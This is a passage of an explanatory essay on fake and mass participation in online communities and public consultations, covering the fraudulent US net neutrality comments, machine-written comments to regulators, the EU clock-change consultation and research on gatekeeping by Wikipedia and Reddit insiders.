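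*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes Reddit's informal code for automated accounts, under which developers are expected to put the word "bot" in the username. This would identify automated accounts if every developer did it. The custom works for people who want the community's goodwill, but it does not restrain someone who intends to deceive.

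AI accounts could also work together. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned of groups of AI personas that keep stable identities, remember past conversations and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. Such a group could make a fringe opinion look like a consensus. The article is a forecast based on what the technology can do and does not document a swarm that captured a community.

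There is less evidence of actual use. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its models, and it rated none above level two on a six-level scale of reach. Models have improved greatly since then, and a company can report only the campaigns it catches. No published case appears to show AI personas deciding a vote in a wiki, forum or open-source project. The clearest recent fraud, at the 2024 Hugo Awards, used false names so crude that the organisers noticed the pattern while counting votes.

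Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, gives one example of how AI accounts vote. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of all upvotes, and that the agent with the most points had made only four posts. Upvotes had almost no relation to a post's length or whether it contained a link, though length and links are poor measures of quality. Moltbook has no human community to deceive, so it cannot show whether AI accounts would succeed in deceiving one.

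Douceur's argument helps identify which defences AI weakens most. A requirement of 500 edits limits false accounts only as long as one person cannot easily do the work of a hundred. AI raises ρ, the attacker's advantage over the weakest honest member, and a community that responds with a harder test will exclude honest newcomers first. Writing style becomes a less useful clue when each persona can have its own, and an operator can also vary when the accounts post. Voting patterns should remain useful for longer, because the accounts still have to vote for the result the operator wants.

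Those patterns look the same whether a machine is running a hundred personas or a hundred people agree. Communities can verify that voters are real people, which again requires an authority, or they can use rules that limit what any bloc can win. Examples include the Hugo rule and bridging-based ranking, which gives more weight to support from people who usually disagree.

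## Mass and fraudulent submissions to public consultations

Government agencies also invite anyone to take part in their decisions, usually by submitting written comments rather than voting. Officials notice when they receive a large number of comments, even though a thousand fake letters should achieve no more than one if officials judge only the arguments. Some companies make a business of submitting comments in bulk.

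### What an agency must do with a comment

Federal agencies in the United States write the detailed rules that put laws into effect. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, gives people a month or two to comment and considers the relevant comments. When it issues the final rule, it must explain its decision in light of those comments. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss quotes the Attorney General's 1941 explanation that an agency needs to hear from the people a rule will affect because its own knowledge "is rarely complete".

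The agency has to answer substantive points, but it doesn't have to do what most commenters want. Suppose 50,000 people send a one-line objection to a limit on a pesticide, and one chemist shows that the agency misread a study of the pesticide's effects. The agency can answer the 50,000 objections in a paragraph, but if it ignores the chemist, a court may strike down the rule. Weiss mentions that courts blocked changes to Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in three states after officials failed to consider comments arguing that the changes would defeat the programme's purpose.

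Herz (2021), in *Mass Comments' Opportunity Costs*, writes that agencies, courts and academics agree that rulemaking is not a referendum. Herz asks what mass comments can then add, since many only repeat a strong preference. But agencies also gain some legitimacy from asking the public. Mendelson (2012), in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail*, notes that scholars have made "bold claims" for rulemaking as a democratic process. Those claims are harder to defend if the number of objectors makes no difference.

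Individual arguments have some effect. *When Will They Listen?* examined rules with a large economic impact and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, much more often than requests for a different policy.

### The net neutrality comments

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies for faster delivery. Supporters call this principle net neutrality. When the FCC proposed to repeal the rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, a record. The New York Attorney General's office investigated and concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021). Both sides had benefited:

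| Position | Source | Fake comments | Names used |
|---|---|---|---|
| For repeal | Firms working for a broadband industry campaign | 8.5 million | Real people's, without their consent |
| Against repeal | A 19-year-old in California | 7.7 million | Invented |
| Against repeal | Unknown | 1.6 million | Many with postal addresses outside the US |

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the industry campaign, or about 50 cents per fake comment. In internal documents, the group discussed giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that collect and sell people's contact details. These firms had agreed to recruit real supporters with advertisements and prizes such as gift cards, but nearly all of them made up the responses.

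BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* traces a chain of contracts from Broadband for America, through a political consultancy and then a second intermediary, to the small advertising firm that supplied the names. BuzzFeed News identifies that firm as LCX Digital. LCX claimed that 1.5 million people had agreed to comment, but it had copied about 1.4 million of the names and addresses from records stolen and posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding.

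The chain of suppliers also protected the companies that paid for the comments. Investigators found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but did not accuse the broadband companies of breaking New York law because they found no evidence that the companies knew directly of the fraud. Only suppliers paid settlements. Three firms agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4.4 million, and LCX, Lead ID and another firm agreed to pay $615,000 in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Lead ID, which had fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, paid $30,000, or two cents per person. Lead generators had also produced more than a million fake comments for other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions.

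Earlier analyses of the comments' wording had suggested that the fakes overwhelmingly favoured repeal. Weiss, who relied on those analyses, counted about 17 million comments for repeal and 5 million against. The second figure cannot be right if the Attorney General's office correctly counted 9.3 million fakes against repeal. The office's investigators had the companies' internal documents, so their figures deserve more trust. Software can group comments that share a phrase, but it can easily miss a campaign whose comments don't.

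The fake comments probably did not decide the outcome. Pai had proposed the repeal before they arrived, and the commissioners approved it three to two along party lines. The campaign's organisers wanted cover for a decision they already expected, so they would not have considered the campaign a failure if it changed no votes.

### Form letters

A mass campaign can be honest, as when an environmental group writes a letter and members who agree with it sign and send it. The senders' consent distinguishes this from the 2017 fraud, even if the letters look alike. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that officials should not dismiss a comment because a group suggested the wording, since companies pay professionals to draft theirs. This is a fair point about sincerity, but a thousand copies of a letter contain no more arguments than one copy.

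Researchers have studied the effect of such campaigns mainly at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Of the 691 campaigns in a table from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, environmental groups sponsored 411, and farming, energy and other industries sponsored 198. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,049 campaigns with other comments on 22 EPA rules and found that the agency was less likely to mention the campaigns when it responded to the public. The 2019 working paper of the same title concluded that the EPA acknowledged campaigns to a limited extent but did not change its rules to suit them.

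That is roughly what one would expect from the law, but it doesn't prove the campaigns were useless. Groups organise letters about the most disputed rules, on which an agency may be least able to make concessions. Some campaigns support a proposal as it stands, and if they help it survive, researchers will find no change.

Letters may also work indirectly, by drawing in politicians who oversee the agency. *Policy Influence* examines this by checking whether lobbying coalitions got what they wanted on a random sample of rules. Coalitions with more members of Congress on their side win more often, and large letter campaigns tend to coincide with congressional support. But a controversial rule could attract both letters and politicians by itself, so this does not show that the letters brought the politicians in.

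### The vote on clock changes that was not a vote

A consultation without fraudulent replies can still give a skewed picture of public opinion. In July and August 2018 the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, asked people online whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year. It received about 4.6 million valid replies, the most for any of its consultations, and 84% favoured abolishing the change. The Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements* (2018) reports that 70% of the replies came from Germany, which had about 16% of the EU's population.

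Nearly 4% of Germans replied, compared with about a third of one percent of everyone else in the EU, because Germans took much more interest. There was no sign of fraud on any scale. The Commission removed repeat replies from the same email address, roughly 150,000 in all, and searched the questionnaires for copied answers from interest groups but found none.

Most respondents in every country except Greece and Cyprus wanted to abolish the clock change, so Germany's large share of the responses did not create the majority, and weighting the countries by population would have left the result much the same. The more serious problem, which weighting cannot fix, is that people who dislike something have more reason to fill in a form about it. More than 90% of respondents rated the importance of getting their preferred outcome at seven or higher out of ten. People who barely notice the clocks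 changing, who may well be the majority, had little reason to reply. The Commission acknowledges this self-selection bias in its report and warns that consultations are not statistically representative.

The Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, nevertheless treated the result as an instruction, telling German television, "If you ask the citizens, then you have to do what the citizens say" (Fortune, 2018). The African Courier put the turnout at 0.89% of the EU's population and reported that a Commission spokesman had described the exercise as a consultation, not a referendum. On 12 September, less than four weeks after the consultation closed, the Commission proposed a law to end the clock changes. The European Parliament backed the idea in 2019, but national governments had not agreed on it years later.

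### Comments written by machines

Many of the fake comments in 2017 came from software that swapped synonyms. Software with three phrases for each of eight parts of a sentence can produce 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. They look varied to somebody reading a few, but a computer can find the template.

In October 2019 Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid leaving that clue. Weiss took the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released that year, and trained it further on old public comments. Over four days, a program submitted 1,001 of the model's comments about proposed changes to Medicaid in Idaho to a federal website. The website accepted them, and they made up 55.3% of all comments on the proposal before Weiss withdrew them. When 108 people recruited online tried to tell the machine's comments from the others, they classified the machine's correctly 49.63% of the time, no better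 than chance. Officials who know Medicaid well might have done better, but GPT-2 was also far weaker than today's models.

Real campaigns have since used AI tools, but it is hard to establish what the tools did. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered two rules that would have charged manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. The district received more than 30,000 written comments, according to CalMatters (2025), and its board rejected the rules seven to five.

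A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, found that more than 20,000 of the comments opposing the rules came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for campaigns. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. The district was suspicious at the time. One email thanked its executive director for opposing a rule that the director's staff had written.

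The district contacted 172 of the people named on the emails to check whether they had sent them. Five replied, and three of those said they knew nothing about the messages. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, adds that a campaigner from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, reached four more people, who all denied sending anything.

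These replies are good evidence that some of the emails were false, but they don't show how many. The false share of the sample could be anywhere from under 2%, if the other 167 people all sent their emails, to about 99%, if none of them did. The people who answered may also differ from the rest, since someone whose name was forged has more reason to reply. By June 2026 the district had not concluded that AI wrote the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*.

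CiviClick denies sending emails without consent or using AI to fabricate them. It says its software asks people how an issue would affect them and then helps turn their answers into a personal letter. It also uses AI to predict who will respond to a campaign. Klink said the emails were part of a wider effort in which almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

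It is also uncertain whether the emails changed the result. People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Futurism reports that Klink said they made "the ultimate difference". But Klink said so in a sponsored article, and a consultant has reason to exaggerate. The board had other reasons to hesitate. A federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any penalties on gas appliances in court, and CalMatters attributes the vote mostly to concern about costs. In the Orange County Board of Supervisors' *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, members of the air district's board who voted against the rules cited costs and the more than 250 people who had spoken in opposition. Reports of the hearing describe speakers on both sides, so that figure probably includes supporters of the rules. If one of the seven had voted the other way,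 the board would have tied, so even a small influence could have mattered.

The Bay Area Council, a business group, opposed parts of a plan to phase out gas water heaters in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company paid by the council sent at least 85 letters to the local air district. The Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) says the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten emails were sent without the consent of the people named on them. That spring, the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

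The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 between April and June 2026. The Chronicle's findings were public by March, so the payment came after at least some of the emails. The council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for. Its spokesman defended its opposition to mandates and said it preferred incentives.

Some newer campaigns fall between a form letter and a forgery. An opinion piece in The Contrarian describes a website that recruited people to write to California's Attorney General about the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. The site asked people about the worst year of their working lives and produced a first-person letter, which they could review before sending. The senders were real and had consented, but the software may have supplied their reasons. Officials can recognise a form letter at a glance, but these letters mislead them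 because a large number of differing letters used to mean that many people had each taken some trouble.

### Countermeasures and the people they shut out

O'Reilly points out that American federal agencies do not have to verify commenters' identities. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required them to confirm that every electronic comment came from a human being. The South Coast district is considering a similar check and, Canary Media reports, has also looked at a secure website for comments. Identity checks address a problem Douceur described: keeping out false identities is impractical unless some authority vouches for real ones.

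Experts quoted in Planning Magazine suggest asking commenters for a postcode. This weak check is easy for residents to pass, but it would not have stopped the 2017 fraud, because the lead generators already had their victims' addresses. Asking people to click a link in a confirmation email would work better against stolen names, but it would also discard many sincere comments, because people ignore such emails. If the South Coast district had counted only people who confirmed, it would have kept two of the 172 comments it checked.

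Strong identity checks, such as requiring an official document, would exclude people who don't have one. They might also deter a worker who wants to report a polluting employer, or an immigrant who does not want to appear in a government database. An agency could verify commenters and then publish their comments without names, but commenters would have to trust the agency to protect their identities.

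Removing duplicates can exclude real people, depending on what counts as a duplicate. Under the Commission's rule of one reply per email address, a couple sharing an address would have lost one of their two replies. Removing identical texts would discard letters from thousands of real people who signed the same one, but keep all the letters that AI had varied. A better method is to group identical letters, answer their argument once and record how many people sent them, although the AI-varied letters would still look like independent opinions.

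Agencies can also use AI to read the comments. Schneier on Security's *AI as Sensemaking for Public Comments* argues that AI could pick out what is distinctive in each person's contribution. That would help an agency find a chemist's correction among 50,000 objections. But a summary that ranks themes by frequency would hide the correction and repeat whatever the largest campaign wanted. The Brennan Center warns that biased systems could diminish the voices of particular communities, which might happen if the software handles comments in poor English badly. O'Reilly adds that better analysis doesn't help when the comments are counterfeit.

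On 30 September 2026, the governor approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1159* (2026). According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill excludes AI systems from terms such as "member of the public" in several laws on public meetings and records. This lets an agency ignore comments that an AI agent makes by itself, but officials still have to identify them and may wrongly suspect someone who used a chatbot to translate a complaint or correct its grammar.

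A second law targets the people who pay for campaigns. State law already prohibited lobbyists and lobbying firms from faking public support. The Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026) describes how the new law extends the ban to organisations that employ lobbyists and forbids them to use people's names without permission. According to a California State Assembly summary, the governor signed the law in July, and its ban on false names covers messages to state officials, so it may not apply to letters sent to a regional air district. The law is still more promising than testing each letter, because it puts no burden on ordinary commenters. However, violations are hard to prove when a client can hire a consultant who hires a software company, as the broadband industry did.

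### Counting heads and weighing arguments

If the FCC had decided by counting comments, the fake ones alone would have put opponents of repeal about 800,000 ahead, mostly because of those submitted by one 19-year-old. When faking a comment costs 50 cents or less, a body that counts comments cannot tell how many people hold a view. Genuine comments also lose value, because opponents can plausibly dismiss them as fake.

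A body that weighs arguments can still learn from comments it cannot trace. The South Coast board could check whether electric heaters require expensive rewiring without knowing who had said so, and 20,000 repetitions would not make the claim any truer. But a letter describing how a family struggled to pay for a new furnace is evidence only if the family exists, so an agency that relies on personal testimony has to check at least the letters that contain it.

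Weighing arguments also gives power to the officials who decide which points are substantive. Companies with lawyers and engineers know how to write comments that qualify, while a resident who can say only that the cost is too high may be answered in the same paragraph as 50,000 others. The number of people who hold a view matters on questions like the clock change, where public preference is much of what a government needs to know. The government can measure that preference by surveying people chosen at random, because a campaign cannot increase its share of a random sample by sending more letters.

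## Whether rule by insiders harms a community or sustains it

An administrator who decides which edits stay has much the same power as an official who decides which comments count as substantive. Critics of this gatekeeping think it slowly drives members away, while defenders think no open community would last without it. Both sides have evidence, but they often measure different outcomes. A wiki's quality, its size and its fairness to members are separate outcomes, and a wiki can do well on one while doing badly on another.

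The argument that insiders do harm has these steps:

1. Every volunteer eventually stops contributing, so a community has to keep recruiting.
2. As insiders gain control, they reject more of what newcomers contribute, including honest work.
3. Newcomers tend to leave when insiders reject their work.
4. The community therefore shrinks, and its output narrows to what interests the people who remain.

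The argument that insiders keep a community alive starts from the same success:

1. A popular open project attracts vandals, advertisers and propagandists as well as helpers.
2. Cleaning up after them is dull, unpaid work, and it takes someone who remembers why the rules exist. Few members will do it for long.
3. Those few need powers to undo, delete and block.
4. A community that wants to survive therefore has to accept their power.

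Most of these steps are compatible, since gatekeeping could be both necessary and harmful. The disagreement is over how much of a community's decline gatekeeping causes and how much power insiders need to do the work.

### Newcomers to Wikipedia after 2006

The number of active editors on English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012) attributes much of the decline to how the community received newcomers.

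Reverts might have increased simply because worse contributors were arriving. To check, the researchers and some volunteer editors judged about 100 randomly chosen newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. They looked at each person's first session of editing, without seeing its date, and separated people who meant well from vandals and pranksters. The well-meaning share fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006 but then held fairly steady. A change in who was arriving therefore cannot explain what happened over the following year:

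| Well-meaning newcomers | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Were still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

These percentages come from small samples. Each half-year had roughly 80 well-meaning newcomers, of whom about five had an edit reverted in early 2006 and about 14 a year later. But retention did not recover in later years, so its drop was not a fluke of one sample.

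Halfaker and colleagues used a regression to predict which well-meaning newcomers would stay. A revert in the first session lowered the odds of staying by about 39% (a coefficient of −0.50), and the deletion of a newcomer's work lowered them by about 55% (−0.80). This supports the claim that rejection drives people away. The results could also be used to estimate how much of the fall in retention came from reverts, but the article does not do this.

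Suppose that the share of newcomers with a reverted edit rose as it did, and nothing else changed. If a revert multiplies the odds of staying by 0.61, an overall rate of 25.6% in early 2006 means that about 26.1% of unreverted newcomers stayed and about 17.7% of reverted ones. A year later, the overall rate would have been:

0.818 × 26.1% + 0.182 × 17.7% ≈ 24.6%

Reverts would then explain one percentage point of a 14-point fall. Even if every reverted newcomer had left for good, retention would have dropped only to about 21%, less than a third of the actual fall. The calculation leaves out deleted articles, hostile messages and the growing complexity of the rules, and insiders were partly responsible for all of these. Still, as Halfaker and colleagues acknowledge, the regression showed retention falling over the years even after controlling for reverts and deletions.

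They also blame the tools that experienced editors use. Among well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted, the share reverted by a bot or by someone using a semi-automatic program rose from zero in 2006 to about 40% by 2010. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert in 2010, editors who had made it by hand replied 56% of the time, while users of Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time. Reverts made with tools seemed to discourage newcomers far more than other reverts did, but that estimate has a very wide margin of error.

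The rules also became harder to change. In 2005 the community accepted 27 of 217 proposed policies and guidelines, and in 2006 it accepted 24 of 348. In 2011 editors proposed only 16. The odds that a change to a rule page would be reverted were about a third higher for an editor who had registered a week earlier than for one who had registered a year earlier. This is evidence of entrenchment, but the study did not test whether newcomers left because the rules had become harder to change.

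### Insider rule or maturity?

Wikipedia may also have shrunk because volunteers had finished the easy work. Halfaker and colleagues reply that editors had rated only 14,072 articles, or 0.36% of the total, as "good". Plenty of work therefore remained, but beginners may not have been able to do it, because bringing an article up to that standard takes sources and skill. Some of the researchers' own evidence also partly supports the idea that the easy work was finished. The articles that newcomers edited in 2009 were four times as long as those they edited in 2004, and edits to longer articles were more likely to be rejected. Reverts could therefore have become more common as articles grew, even if insiders' attitudes never changed.

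Wikipedia was also competing with other websites for people's time. Facebook was growing quickly when Wikipedia began to decline, and one wiki's history is not enough to separate the effect of competition from other possible causes. In 2018, TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill repeated most of the analysis on several hundred of Wikia's largest wikis in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) gives the number of wikis as 740, while the Community Data Science Collective's blog post about the study, *Revisiting the 'Rise and Decline'* (2018), gives it as 769. Shaw and Hill's test of the iron law used a similar sample, so the two studies probably share most of their data.

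The average wiki grew for three or four years and then declined. Newcomers became less likely to stay as a wiki aged. Those whose edits were reverted had roughly half the odds of staying that others had, which is very close to what Halfaker and colleagues found for all newcomers to Wikipedia (a coefficient of −0.68). Because the wikis started in different years, TeBlunthuis and colleagues could separate a wiki's age from the calendar date. The wikis declined at similar ages but on different dates, so Facebook is unlikely to have caused the decline.

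The study doesn't rule out maturity as an explanation, because wikis become both more complete and more controlled by insiders as they age. Many of these wikis also covered a single game or television series. Interest in a series fades after its last episode, and because series end on different dates, controlling for the calendar date would not remove that effect.

Two of the results fit poorly with gatekeeping as the main cause. Rejection was much rarer on these wikis than on Wikipedia, yet they followed a similar path of growth and decline. The rejection rate rose during a wiki's first year, stayed level for most of its life, and began to climb again in the fourth year, around the time the number of active editors tended to fall. If rejection were driving the decline, it would probably have risen earlier. TeBlunthuis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions, and the Community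 Data Science Collective says that no existing research, including its own, explains the pattern satisfactorily.

Hill has since taken a firmer view. In an interview with Joseph (2025), in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites*, Hill rejected the idea that contributions fall because the easy tasks are done. Hill said that attempts to contribute keep rising, but getting a contribution accepted becomes harder. The interview gives no figures for this. Rising attempts would count against the view that newcomers stopped coming, but people may keep trying to help with a nearly complete encyclopedia and do it less well. Stack Overflow's decline has the same two competing explanations.

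An experiment could settle more than further correlations would. The Wikimedia Foundation gave some new editors on 27 non-English Wikipedias a homepage that suggested easy tasks. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reports that, among 244,060 newcomers, those given the homepage were slightly more likely to make a first edit, but it had no effect on whether they stayed, how much they edited or how good their edits were. Experienced editors could still revert newcomers' work as before, so the experiment did not test gatekeeping. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign some well-meaning newcomers to editors who repair flawed edits instead of reverting them.

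Nobody seems to have tested whether gatekeeping also narrows what a community produces. Halfaker and colleagues cite research showing that women made only 9% of Wikipedia's edits and that articles of particular interest to women were shorter, but those figures cover a single point in time. To link the gap to insiders' power, researchers would have to show that it widened as insiders gained control, or that insiders rejected women's work more often than comparable work by men.

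### Who does the valuable work

The defence of insiders depends partly on how much of the work they do. Aniket Kittur and colleagues examined this in 2007, using every edit to English Wikipedia up to July 2006. According to doc.surf's *Academic studies about Wikipedia*, administrators made roughly half of all edits in 2003 but only 10% in 2006, even though the average administrator was making more than five times as many edits as before. Unless the number of administrators fell, everyone else's edits must have grown at least 45-fold. Counting the words people changed gave a similar result.

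In *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (2007), Reid Priedhorsky and colleagues measured editors' contributions by how often people viewed their words, rather than by edit counts, which treat a corrected comma like a new paragraph. An editor who wrote 100 words that stayed on a page for 1,000 views was credited with 100,000 word-views. By this measure, a tenth of one percent of editors had contributed nearly half of the encyclopedia's value.

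The two results are compatible because they concern different groups. Kittur and colleagues counted people with administrators' powers, while Priedhorsky and colleagues counted frequent contributors, many of whom held no office. Together the results suggest that Wikipedia depended heavily on a small core of writers but much less on administrators' writing. This weakens the argument that insiders deserve power because they make the product, since prolific writers don't need the right to block people.

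Administrators can still defend their powers by citing maintenance work. Deleting an advertisement adds nothing to anyone's word-view count, but it benefits readers. Halfaker and colleagues cite evidence that vandalism was staying visible for less and less time. By mid-2012, the bot ClueBot NG was removing more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Judged by how quickly vandalism was removed, the same tools that discouraged newcomers were a success.

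### What a stricter gate costs

Hill told Joseph that raising barriers is "a legitimate and rational way of keeping out the bad stuff", but that it also keeps out good work without anyone noticing. The manager of one fan site was proud of its new restrictions. Hill's team found that the restrictions had prevented more than 70% of bad contributions but had also cut good ones by 20% to 40%, which no one in the community had realised.

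Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much of the incoming material is bad. Take 100 contributions and a restriction that stops 70% of the bad ones:

| Mix before the restriction | Bad contributions avoided | Good contributions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad, 90 good | 7 | 18–36 |
| 50 bad, 50 good | 35 | 10–20 |

Whether rule by insiders harms or sustains a community also depends on how much damage a bad contribution can do. A joke in an article about a cartoon wastes a few seconds of a reader's time, but a false accusation against a living person can ruin their reputation. Wikipedia tightened its rules on biographies after a well-known case of libel, which gave insiders a reason to be strict that was unrelated to protecting their own position.

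Restrictions also help and harm different people. Insiders see the vandalism that a restriction prevents, because they would have had to clean it up, but they never meet the newcomers it turns away. They could sincerely believe a restriction is working well after it has become too strict.

### Larger communities and stronger administrators

Research on the building game Minecraft suggests that the most successful communities tend to have strong administrators, which is the opposite of what we would expect if strong insiders ruined communities. Amateurs run thousands of separate Minecraft servers and can install plugins, small additions to the software, that restrict who may enter or create ranks of officials. *Governing online goods* (Frey, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier study by Seth Frey and Robert Sumner, which found that administrators had more power on servers whose players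 were more numerous and more engaged.

Frey and colleagues then compared 9,800 Minecraft servers, 67,000 Reddit communities and 45 unofficial servers for the game World of Warcraft. Communities that were older, larger or more engaging generally had more rules. For Minecraft, the researchers counted governance plugins instead of written rules.

Success here means size, age and continued participation, none of which measures whether the administrators were fair. Frey and colleagues accept that elaborate rules could be either a cause or an effect of success. A popular server attracts more cheats and strains its hardware, so its administrators need more tools. Plugins also indicate only what administrators can do, not how often they do it. The results still count against the claim that concentrated power soon kills a community. But Minecraft players mostly want a pleasant place to play, and may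 put up with a ruler that unpaid encyclopedia writers would reject.

More recent work on written rules also finds that size matters most. *Federating Governance* (Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong, 2026) compared 6,660 servers on Mastodon, a social network made up of independently run sites. Larger servers had longer rules that covered a wider range of subjects and were harder to read. Such rules might put newcomers off, but the study measured the text of the rules and not who left.

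*The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg, 2026) tracks the rules of 2,281 Reddit communities from 2011 to 2023. Larger communities were more likely to adopt every kind of rule studied, whether or not related communities had adopted it. This fits the view that growth creates problems that informal customs cannot handle. But rules also spread through people who moderated several communities at once. If two communities shared a moderator, the odds that one would copy the other's rule against off-topic posts were about 2.3 times as high (e^0.82). Rules on harassment and advertising did not spread this way. Some rules may therefore reflect what a moderator is used to more than what the members need.

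Van Koevering and colleagues' data do not support their claim that the trend towards heavier regulation is irreversible. Communities moved to a heavier set of rules 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times, so about two in five moves were towards lighter rules. Some of these moves may be classification errors, because the AI model that sorted the rules into categories agreed with human judges only 67% of the time. The study also does not measure whether communities did better or worse after adding rules, and the trend could accompany either outcome.

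### When members complain or leave

Defenders of strong insiders often add that leaders have reason to govern well because members can always leave, and leaders who govern badly will lose their community. The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving "exit" and complaining "voice". Smith and Hill estimated how closely each was linked to change in the Reddit communities they studied.

The estimated chance that a rule or moderator would change within about a month was 22% in a community with 0.10 negative mentions of moderators a day and 38% in one with 1.23. The chance varied little with departures, from 32% when no active members left to 33% when 2.2% of them did. Complaints were no more effective when more people were leaving.

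The threat of exit therefore seems to be a weak restraint on moderators, at least when departures are at ordinary levels. Moderators may not notice a small loss, or may be glad to see their critics go. The study cannot show what would happen if a fifth of the members left at once, because that almost never happened. It also measures only change, not improvement, so a new rule that banned complaints about moderators would count as much as one that addressed them.

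Members' approval of their moderators is a separate outcome. Smith and Hill cite two 2025 studies, by Galen Weld and colleagues and by Leon Leibmann and colleagues, as evidence that members view moderators more favourably after new ones join. This suggests that sharing the work more widely can improve a community's opinion of its leaders. But approval is an imperfect guide to fairness, because people the moderators have banned can no longer post their opinions in the community.

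Interviews give a better idea of why leaders change course. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of Reddit communities, fan wikis and independent social-media servers. Some had loosened their rules to win people back. On one wiki, leaders relaxed the rules after members complained of feeling suffocated by them. Activity on a forum about a television series collapsed because the series had ended, and its moderators then considered allowing jokes and fan fiction.

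In other communities the insiders did too little. On a forum where members exchanged goods by post, the moderators made no rules against scams, and participation fell as people stopped feeling safe. Members voted in new leaders, who began to require photographs of the goods. On a fan wiki, administrators ignored discriminatory abuse until others replaced them. These accounts come from leaders who had reason to criticise their predecessors. They still suggest a weakness in the argument that insiders do harm, because newcomers can also leave a community where nobody keeps order.

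### Rules that bind the officials

A community that needs people with power can still limit how they use it. In *The limits of peer production*, Kreiss, Finn and Turner (2011) draw on Max Weber to defend bureaucracy on these grounds. They criticize scholars who praised online collaboration for replacing rigid hierarchies with free cooperation.

In a bureaucracy as Weber described it, written rules define what each official may do. Officials must set aside their private loyalties and treat everyone in the same position alike. People who once needed family or friends to get a post can earn one through a recognised qualification. Because the rules are explicit, someone wronged by an official can cite them and demand a remedy. Without formal rules, Kreiss and colleagues argue, charismatic individuals can appoint and dismiss whomever they like, and a person they treat badly can do little except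 leave. This is more serious given Smith and Hill's results, which suggest that leaving changes very little.

This is close to Freeman's argument about the women's movement, with more emphasis on the individual's right to redress. For example, the founder of one fan wiki in Kiene and colleagues' interviews came back after six months away, decided the rules were too lax and changed them without consulting the other administrators. Croatian Wikipedia, where no written policy limited blocking, is a much more serious case. It kept a large readership throughout, so anyone judging it by the size of its audience would have missed the harm.

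Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia's enormous body of written rules overwhelmed newcomers. This seems to conflict with Kreiss and colleagues' argument, but that argument supports rules that limit administrators, such as when they may block somebody, rather than rules that tell contributors how to format a citation. A community could have strict limits on its officials and a short, simple guide for everyone else. Studies that only count rules cannot distinguish that community from one that places many demands on newcomers and none on administrators.

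The essay also has weaknesses. It compares real online communities with an ideal bureaucracy, while acknowledging that bureaucracies rarely work as they do on paper and can end up serving their own survival. It also offers no measurements, and researchers have measured fair treatment, the outcome it focuses on, less than any other. The study of Wikipedia's elected administrators, for example, recorded how active they were but not whether their blocks were fair. A direct test would compare how often members win appeals against officials in communities with and without written limits on the officials' powers.

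Written limits also need somebody to enforce them. Kreiss and colleagues' best examples come from employment, where a worker who faces discrimination can sue and a court can overrule the manager. English Wikipedia has its Arbitration Committee for this purpose, but Reddit communities have no equivalent of their own.

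## Selection and voting rules meant to resist organised minorities

Written limits restrain people who already hold office. A community can also make it harder for an organised minority to take control in the first place, for example by drawing decision-makers by lot or requiring support from opposing camps. These rules give power to other people, usually those who run the draw or write the scoring software.

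### Drawing a panel by lot

Take a community of a million members, in which a faction of 20,000 is far keener to vote than everyone else:

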